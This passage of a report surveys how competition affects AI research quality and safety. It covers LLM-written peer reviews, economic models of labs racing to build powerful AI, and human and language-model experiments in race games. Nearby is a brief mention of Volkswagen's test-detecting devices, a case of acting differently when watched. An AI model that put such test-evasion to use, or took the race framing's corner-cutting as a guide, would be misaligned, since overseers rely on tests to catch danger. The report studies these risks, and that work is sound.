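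Reviewers use language models too. Pangram Labs, another seller of detection software, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference were written entirely by language models. Both companies benefit from concern about the problem, and detectors make mistakes. Even if the true share were half as large, thousands of authors would have received reviews that no person had written.

Such lapses also occur outside AI research. Chesterman and Loy cite a 2024 article in a materials science journal that began, "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Neither the authors nor the reviewers removed it. Language models would have caused some of this trouble even without a rush into AI, but a rush makes it worse because overloaded reviewers and authors hurrying to meet a deadline have more reason to hand their work to a language model.

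### Papers with money from large technology companies

Company money might affect quality by changing what researchers study and whom they cite. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of papers whose acknowledgements named a company as a funder rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

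Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with no funding. The industry-funded papers also cited newer work and were slightly more likely to cite each other.

Gnewuch and Ruas show who gets attention, but more citations don't mean better or more careful research. Companies may fund fashionable subjects or well-known researchers, and their money buys computing power for experiments that others can't run. Authors who favor recent work in their citations may be neglecting older ideas, or may simply be studying newer subjects. Relying on acknowledgements also misses some company research, since employees may not thank their own employer for funding.

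### What a crowded field gains

Competition also has advantages. It gives researchers a reason to work hard and publish promptly. When two teams solve the same problem independently, each team's results can be checked against the other's. In structural biology, later teams recovered most of the quality that the first had lost. Correction can be much faster in AI when researchers release their code and data.

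Having many users also makes shared tools worth building. Someone who fixes a fault in a popular software library helps everyone who uses it, and people are more likely to find the flaws in a benchmark that thousands of them run. Important claims attract scrutiny too. In 2022 DeepMind researchers published an influential formula for how large a model to train with a given amount of computing power. Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed some of the data from a chart in the paper and found that one of the paper's three estimates did not fit the data well and was far less precise than reported.

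One example can't show how often this happens. The extra scrutiny probably goes mostly to famous results, while errors remain in papers that few people read. Crowding also helps less when every team uses the same data and software, because they may all repeat the same mistake.

### Has anyone measured safety research separately?

None of these studies, including the conference experiments, reports separate results for research on making AI systems safe. Lu and colleagues put work on explaining models' decisions and resisting deliberate attacks in the same AI category as face recognition and QR codes. Gnewuch and Ruas divide the papers they study into areas such as language and vision.

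The closest figure to a measure of research quality comes from an earlier study cited by Gnewuch and Ruas. It found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Such ties could make researchers less independent by influencing which questions they ask, but they don't show that the answers are wrong.

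The rush could help or harm safety research. It brings more people, better tools and more capable models to study. But safety researchers submit to many of the same conferences as other AI researchers, where they face the same tired reviewers. Errors in safety research may also matter more if a company relies on a faulty test when it releases a product. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the rates of errors, retractions and successful replications in safety papers with those in other AI papers from the same conferences.

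### Limits, fees and reviewing duties

Some conferences, including AAAI, IJCAI and CVPR, limit how many papers one person may submit. This reduces the number of reviews these conferences need and encourages prolific authors to submit their best work. But it can also prevent students from submitting a paper with a supervisor who has already reached the limit.

Conferences can also charge for submissions. IJCAI introduced a $100 fee for its 2026 conference, with an exemption for papers whose authors had no other submission. A fee can pay for reviewing, but $100 is much harder for a researcher in a poor country to afford than for a large company. The exemption protects people who submit one paper, but not a poorly funded group that submits several.

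ICLR, ICML and other venues have introduced reciprocal reviewing, under which people who submit more must review more. Lu and colleagues argue that this could narrow the field further by giving prolific authors more say over what gets published.

They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 scientists over 120 rounds of submissions. Five prolific scientists with similar interests submit an average of 20 papers a round, and the other 95 submit two each. Three reviewers score every paper, and the best quarter get in. A scientist's weight in the choice of reviewers is

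1 + ρk

where *k* is the number of papers the scientist submits and ρ is the strength of the reviewing duty. The simulation used values of 0, 3 and 15 for ρ. As it rose, the accepted papers clustered more tightly around the tastes of the prolific five.

The formula shows where their influence comes from. With average submissions, and before organisers match papers to reviewers by topic, the five have these shares of the total weight:

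| Rule | Share of the five prolific scientists |
|---|---|
| No reviewing duty (ρ = 0) | 5% |
| Moderate duty (ρ = 3) | 31% |
| Strong duty (ρ = 15) | 34% |
| Strong duty, and at most five papers each | 11% |

The five submit 34% of all papers, so a strong reviewing duty makes them do roughly their share of the reviewing. The last row applies the same formula with a submission limit and is not part of the simulation. Combining the duty with the limit would remove most of the extra influence while still requiring more reviewing from those who submit more.

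The simulation also leaves out the reason for the policy. Its scientists can always supply enough reviews of the same standard, so reciprocal reviewing can't relieve anyone's workload or improve anyone's judgement. Its reviewers penalise distance from their own taste 7.5 times as heavily as low quality, and a paper counts as low quality if it strays from its author's usual subject. Lu and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect could exist, not as a prediction. Conferences could test for the effect by randomly assigning reviewers under different rules and comparing the papers accepted.

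### Rewarding those who come second

None of these rules makes being first less valuable. In the invented example above, the scientist hurried because the runner-up got only half the credit. If the runner-up got 80%, the careful version would be the better choice even if the scientist were certain to have a rival.

SIEPR's *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief by Hill and Stein, describes "scoop protection" policies, under which a journal will still publish a paper if another team has recently published similar work. In 2017 the biology journal eLife said it would not penalise a paper because a similar one had appeared a few weeks or months earlier. Under such a policy, the second paper can also serve as a useful replication. The brief doesn't test whether these policies have made anyone slow down, and the policies can't change how much attention other researchers give to whoever published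 first.

SIEPR also recommends public funding for large collaborative projects whose members share the credit, like the structural genomics groups. An AI version could pay teams to repeat important experiments or build careful tests, and judge them on accuracy and coverage. That might suit safety testing, where a reliable result is often worth more than an early one. It would do less for researchers hoping to join a frontier lab, because an early, widely noticed paper could still get them a much better-paid job.

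## What do economic models say a race does to safety?

Structural biologists who faced a rival finished sooner and did rougher work. An AI company in a similar position could save time by testing its systems less or protecting them less well. Economists and philosophers have modelled that choice mathematically. Their models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but they don't measure what any company does.

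### A worked contest

Suppose *N* firms compete to build a powerful AI system, and each puts a share *x* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the firms' speed added together. The winner causes a disaster with probability *x*, and then nobody gets the prize. If one firm chooses *y* while each of the others chooses *x*, it can expect this fraction of the prize:

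y / (y + (N − 1)x) × (1 − y)

More speed raises the first factor, the chance of winning, and lowers the second, the chance that a win is safe. The firm stops adding speed when the two effects balance. If all the firms make the same choice, they balance when

(N − 1) / (Nx) = 1 / (1 − x), which gives x = (N − 1) / (2N − 1)

Economists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium because no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 47% with ten.

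All the firms would do better if they slowed down together. Three firms that each run at a speed of 40% can each expect 20% of the prize, which rises to 30% if all three slow to 10%. But a firm that then sped up to 29% could expect 42%, so an agreement to slow down would not last without enforcement.

So far the losers get nothing. In practice they may gain from a rival's safe success, for example by using the technology or owning shares in the winner. If each loser receives a fraction *b* of the prize after a safe win, the equilibrium condition becomes

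N(1 − 2x) = (1 − x)(1 + b(N − 1))

| Firms | Risk if losers get nothing | Risk if losers get half the prize (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 10 | 47% | 31% |

Sharing the gains reduces the risk because a firm that loses the race still gets some of them. If losers got as much as the winner, no firm would have a reason to give up safety for speed.

### What teams know about each other

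*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this kind. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between zero and one. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which is safe with probability *s*.

A low μ means a team can easily make up for weak capability by taking fewer precautions. When μ is one, a team that drops all precautions can make up for even the largest possible capability gap, but when μ is five, it can make up for only a fifth of that gap.

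The model also includes enmity, *e*. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
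| μ = 1, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| μ = 5, two teams | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| μ = 5, five teams | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The model's most surprising result is that the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, is never higher than in the other columns. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate. When every team's capability is known to all, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. For example, if the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety level to 0.2 to overtake, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (a 40% chance of a safe result that it values at 0.5), so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would overtake it.

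An extra team usually adds to the danger. When capabilities are public, this is because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone. The exception is in the middle column when capability matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks there and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the first column, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Labs can now learn a good deal about their rivals' released models from public rankings, which probably moves them towards the last column, although labs can still hide unreleased models.

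### Racing for a prize with negative value

In both models so far, a firm loses only what it could have won if there is a disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows why firms might keep racing even if a disaster would also ruin their owners and staff, and the likely harm exceeded the likely gain. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.

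When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative for a firm, but firms keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this is because a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win.

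Suppose a firm values building AGI safely at 100, a rival building it safely at zero, and a disaster at −150, whoever causes it. Whoever builds AGI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If nobody builds it, the firm gets zero. If only the rival races, the firm's expected payoff is −75. If both race and each is equally likely to win, it is −50. The firm would much prefer that nobody raced, but if its rival races, it does better by racing too.

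The expected loss of 75 from a disaster is the same whether the firm races or stays out, so it doesn't affect the decision. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Investment theory normally predicts that people will wait when uncertainty is great, but the prospect of a disaster that would ruin both sides can remove the advantage of waiting.

This reasoning depends on the rival going ahead whatever the firm does. If the firm could make its rival stop by stopping first, it would avoid the expected loss of 75.

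Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but that the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can spend more on both speed and safety.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster labs would go in a race than under a common rule that limits all of them. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

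In one model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They spend another 5% on safety research and use the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months. Using a capable system and training a stronger one are both dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time and makes both safer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

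If the labs survive, one of them wins half of the industry's value. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with about 33% if all three are tied.

Would a lab accept another month of delay? That depends on how much the month reduces the industry's cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, delay costs the labs only the discount on later profits, 0.25% a month, so they accept a month that cuts the hazard by at least that much. In a race, a lab that delays also loses ground to its rivals, and it ignores the danger that its own speed creates for them. It therefore accepts the month only if the industry's hazard would fall by at least

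Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here *r* is the discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three labs, the threshold is 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as under the common rule. The takeoff period lasts 18 months when labs race and would last 69 months under the common rule.

Gan separates the two causes by removing them one at a time:

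| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts all of the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. If the labs already count all of the hazard they create, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger from its speed gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

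In Gan's model, adding labs makes the race faster. Two labs would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, while four would spend 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed. If each new lab brings its own hazard instead, labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

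Better safety research also helps less than one might expect, because racing labs respond by speeding up. In the model, research that produced knowledge 25% faster would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their old speed, but only to 66% once they sped up.

### How much of this comes from the inputs?

Several of the most striking numbers are inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain labs moving that fast despite such danger, but it can't show that the real contest is that strong.

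If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The gap between those two chances is then 21 percentage points rather than 69, and the contest accounts for 44% of it on average. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, 50% research is not an equilibrium, however strong the contest is. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5–10%, although those estimates don't assume development at full speed.

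The 69 months also come from an extreme policy. Under the common rule, labs almost stop capability research and finish only because their computing power keeps doubling. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, it would at best lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. The rule also maximises the labs' joint profits, so it doesn't count what customers would gain from better AI or what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

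The model is a more reliable guide to whether labs race too fast than to how much too fast they race. In the model, they race too fast whenever a head start brings private gains, some of the danger falls on others, and delay makes development safer.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues that this description is wrong if the danger is large enough.

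In the post's model, each side either builds superintelligence or holds back. If both build, each is equally likely to win. Let a safe win be worth 10, a rival's safe win −10, a disaster −90 and nobody building zero. The expected results for one side are:

| Chance that the winner causes disaster | This side's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Build | +5 | −4.5 |
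| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −14 |
| 20% | Build | −10 | −18 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −26 |

At 5%, each side does better by building whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each side does better by matching the other, whether that means building or holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Both sides holding back is now an equilibrium, so neither would want to break an agreement it trusted the other to keep.

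If *W* is the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss from disaster, the game changes at a disaster probability of

W / (W + D)

With these numbers, the threshold is 10%. If a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody loses if both hold back.

However, each side decides based on its own estimates. A chief executive who thinks their company is unusually careful, or who expects enormous benefits from winning, may face a prisoner's dilemma where outsiders see a stag hunt. A stag hunt can also end badly, because both sides racing is an equilibrium too.

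### Seeing a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and then examine why such an agreement might be difficult. Executives risk little by endorsing a joint pause that nobody is offering, but their answers are what we would expect in a stag hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do.

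In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady pace until one or both stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier creates a risk of disaster, which ends when both firms have stopped.

Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3% if its rival stood still. The firm will want to continue while the month carries a 1% risk of disaster, and to stop once the risk reaches 3%. If both firms can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past that point, because the first to stop knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. They may still go further than is best for them jointly, because each ignores the profits its progress takes from the other. They also go at least as far as a monopolist would.

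Stopping first is less attractive when the rival takes time to notice, because the firm that stops loses business in the meantime while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, but they race for too long because each would rather stop second.

In one numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if detection takes more than 15 years on average (taking the model's unit of time as a year). However, the example assumes that disaster would strike after an average of one year of racing, which gives firms an unusually strong reason to stop.

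Distrust can do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be either rational or a type that never stops. In the same example, with an average detection delay of two years, their formulas give three possibilities:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | They may both stop at once or race until disaster |
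| Above about 17% | They may stop at once, and are less likely to race forever as trust rises |

If each firm has a 50% chance of being irrational, meaning that it never stops racing, two rational firms will both race forever at most about 4% of the time. But there is a 75% chance that at least one firm is irrational, in which case the disaster happens anyway.

Faster detection can make cooperation harder. Suppose the chance that a rival is rational is about 8%. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, rational firms may agree to stop together, because waiting for proof would mean years of extra danger. If the news arrives sooner, each firm prefers to wait for proof, and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about seven months.

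Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but they modeled a different kind of information from Fudenberg and Koh. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose their safety level once. A leader who knows that a rival is close has a reason to cut corners, and no team can respond to what another does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms advance in step and learn whether a rival has stopped, so each can make its own restraint depend on the other's.

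Both findings could therefore apply to AI companies. A published test score showing that two labs are equally advanced may make them both go faster, while reliable evidence that one lab has halted training may persuade the other to halt too. In practice, these two kinds of information are hard to separate, because an inspector who can confirm that a lab has stopped may also learn how advanced its work is.

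### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the language model insults people or gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers or it has to pay a fine. Each agency can reduce such accidents by paying for further safety training.

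An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its competitors. In Mankiw and Whinston's model, this business stealing makes too many firms enter a market, but here it rewards safety. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that they spend about 29% more than that amount when three agencies sell moderately similar services and accident risk halves whenever safety data doubles.

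But adding competitors can lower the total level of safety, because each new agency leaves the others with less business and so less reason to invest. The company that supplies the language model may also spend too little on safety, because it can't charge the agencies for the full benefit they receive. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the result applies to everyday errors whose costs fall on the firm that made them.

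### What decides the direction of the effect

A change to the worked contest shows how competition can push either way. Suppose that delay is costly even without a rival, so that the prize is worth *x* times its full value. A single firm then maximises *x*(1 − *x*) and accepts a 50% risk. Suppose also that customers care about safety, so that a firm's chance of winning is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*)ᶜ, where *c* measures how much safety helps it win. With *N* firms, the equilibrium satisfies

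x / (1 − x) = (2N − 1) / (N + c(N − 1))

| How much safety helps a firm win | Risk with one firm | Risk with three firms | Risk with ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (c = 0) | 50% | 63% | 66% |
| Somewhat (c = 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A lot (c = 3) | 50% | 36% | 34% |

Competition makes the firms more careful only when *c* is above one. Customers can notice when a chatbot gives bad advice and switch to another, so *c* may be high for ordinary faults. It is probably much lower for a rare catastrophe, which customers can't observe in advance and would also harm people who never bought the product. As competition increases, a company could therefore become more careful about ordinary faults and less careful about catastrophic ones.

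The benefit of slowing down also depends on how people learn to make AI safe. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows with time, so each extra month helps. If labs learned nothing during the delay, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not make them go slower. If researchers need access to more capable systems to learn how to control them, a delay may help, but by less than Gan's model assumes.

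Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on the danger ending when development stops. They also consider a technology that remains dangerous after firms stop improving it. In that case, stopping can't remove the existing risk, so firms stop only if further progress would increase it enough. Raising the risk by the same amount at every stage prolongs this race, because firms that already expect a disaster have less future profit to protect.

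## How do people behave in races, and what happened in other industries?

The race models assume that each firm works out its best choice and expects its rivals to do the same, but people may behave differently. Researchers have therefore put volunteers into simplified AI races, and economists have used records from other industries to compare how safe or honest firms were when they faced more or less competition.

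### Racing for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them with strangers. Each player ran an imaginary company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and also paid slightly more that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

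Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum for that game (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

These payoffs give the following average earnings, in points, for someone who makes the same choice in every round:

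| Maximum risk | Play Safe against a Safe rival | Play Unsafe against a Safe rival | Play Safe against an Unsafe rival | Play Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe earns more points whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the rival's choice, as in a stag hunt. But players could also mix their choices, and choosing Unsafe occasionally could be profitable even when the maximum risk was high. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, someone who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always played Safe would win by half a step, with a 10% chance of a setback, and earn 99 points on average.

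Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict Unsafe play. But after the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels, and their taste for gambling made no detectable difference. The researchers added the version with a 10% maximum risk after seeing the early results, and players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

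They then searched for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made after the first round. The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. When the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607), which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. That estimate applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves and whose lead or deficit was average.

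The researchers found this pattern only after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. The statistical model they had registered in advance also gives a weaker result, with odds about 1.3 times as high and a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. That model lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, so it attributes less of the similarity between partners to copying. It may underestimate copying, because copying would itself raise a pair's general level.

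### Did falling behind make people reckless?

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its data support. In the simpler statistical models, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. Only when the model allows the effect to vary with both players' last moves does being behind go with more Unsafe play, and then only for some players. The fullest version gives these estimates:

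| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 26% lower |
| Safe | Unsafe | 7% lower |
| Unsafe | Safe | 19% higher |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 23% higher |

The estimate in the top row is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the model leaves out players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were more likely to choose it again. This may be because choosing Unsafe is how they got ahead. Giving one player in each pair a random head start would separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put players there.

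The rules also made Unsafe less risky for players who were behind, because only winners could suffer a setback. A player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe for the rest of the game and earn more in every round at no risk. Some trailing players may have chosen Unsafe for this reason, so their choices are weak evidence of fear.

Two other features limit what the experiment can show about AI companies. Every player had a rival, so there is no comparison group that played without competition. And a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while an AI disaster would also harm people outside the race. If Unsafe choices could have wiped out a stranger's earnings, players might have taken fewer risks out of concern for the stranger, or more risks because someone else would bear the loss.

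### Can language models stand in for people?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers may want to use language models as players instead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the first five rounds played by the human participants with those of seven models, each playing the same game against a copy of itself.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
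|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano resembled people only in its average behavior, so testing it alone could have misled a researcher into thinking that language models behave like people. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The models' play was also less varied. The researchers sorted all the games into eleven common patterns and found games played by people in every pattern, but games played by Claude Opus 5 in only two.

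Telling a model in its instructions that its company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulation of an AI race could therefore produce nearly any result its designer wrote into the instructions. Among the human players, taste for risk had almost no effect.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They conclude that such simulations can't replace human participants. Language models may still help find confusing instructions or loopholes in a game before people play it.

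A theoretical model by Fernández Domingos and Han predicted human behaviour no better. The model's players gradually adopt whichever strategies earn the most. At its standard settings, it predicts about 99% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. It comes close to the human results only if its players respond weakly to their earnings and often pick a strategy at random.

### Role-playing the AI race

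Simulation games trade control for realism. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, teams usually play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. Each turn they decide which AI research to pursue and take any political action they can think of, in secret if they like. A facilitator decides what happens. Near the end, players may build AI powerful enough to transform society, and a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

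*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 simulation games of an AI race, played between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies in the games almost always ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own decisions. Teams also cheated on agreements, for example by signing a treaty to halt dangerous research and continuing it in secret. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, but agreements they made in the last few turns often collapsed.

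This is poor evidence of how often such things would really happen. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper with a fourth researcher. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and several games took place at conferences of effective altruists, a community unusually concerned about AI risk. A player who has read about AI races may act one out because that seems to be the point of the game.

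Such exercises are better for discovering problems than for measuring them. If one team finds a way to evade an inspection rule, the people writing a real rule can close that gap, even if few teams would find it. Researchers could learn more by randomly giving some groups reliable inspections and others none, and having judges who don't know the study's purpose score the results.

### When customers want the unsafe option

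Real companies have more at stake than £2, but economists can rarely assign them to compete. The most detailed study of competition and misconduct instead uses differences between neighbourhoods. New York State lets private garages and dealers test whether cars meet pollution limits, and it fixes the price of a test. These businesses therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by illegally passing cars that should fail, which pollutes the air for everyone else.

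*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the station the next year. The pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each extra station within 0.2 miles, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, the area and the year. Only about 7% of cars failed, so this is equivalent to roughly one failure in 80 becoming a pass. The first nearby rival had about three times that effect.

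The best evidence that stations were cheating comes from a change in the rules between model years. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored warnings, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car has checked itself. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators still reset, but newer cars could pass with only one, which made this harder to do on them. An extra rival station raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points. It had almost no effect on newer cars or on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

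Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose, so nearby stations shouldn't affect their pass rates. Bennett and colleagues expected these rates not to rise with the number of neighbours, and they didn't, but they fell by about 0.8 points for each one. These stations performed very few of the tests, but a difference this large suggests that areas with many stations are unusual in ways the researchers couldn't fully account for.

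Bennett and colleagues also say that new stations led the race to the bottom. New stations responded more strongly to each rival than established ones did, but they started out stricter. By the study's own estimates, a new station passed more cars than an established one only if it had at least five rivals nearby, and the average station had fewer than two.

Car makers may respond to competition in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition to more cheating, using measurements of cars' actual emissions. Laboratory tests were less reliable because Volkswagen had fitted its cars with devices that detected testing.

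### Credit ratings and airlines

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In industries and years where Fitch had a larger share of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately. Bennett and colleagues cite this as misconduct that was legal but harmful to society.

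A later paper by Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang, published in 2015, disputes the link. After accounting for lasting differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose companies deserved better ratings anyway. The case shows how competition could corrupt a paid judge, but the emissions tests are stronger evidence that this happens.

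The best-known study of airlines, Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profit margins later had more accidents, mainly among the smaller carriers. Struggling airlines may have cut back on maintenance or training, although weak management could have caused both the low profits and the accidents.

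American airlines' accident rate kept falling after Congress let them compete freely on fares and routes in 1978. Competition can reduce profits and might therefore make flying more dangerous, but better aircraft and federal safety rules may have outweighed any such effect. Rose's study supports a narrower worry, that a company short of money may spend less on precautions that nobody would miss at first.

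### Hospitals that competed on quality

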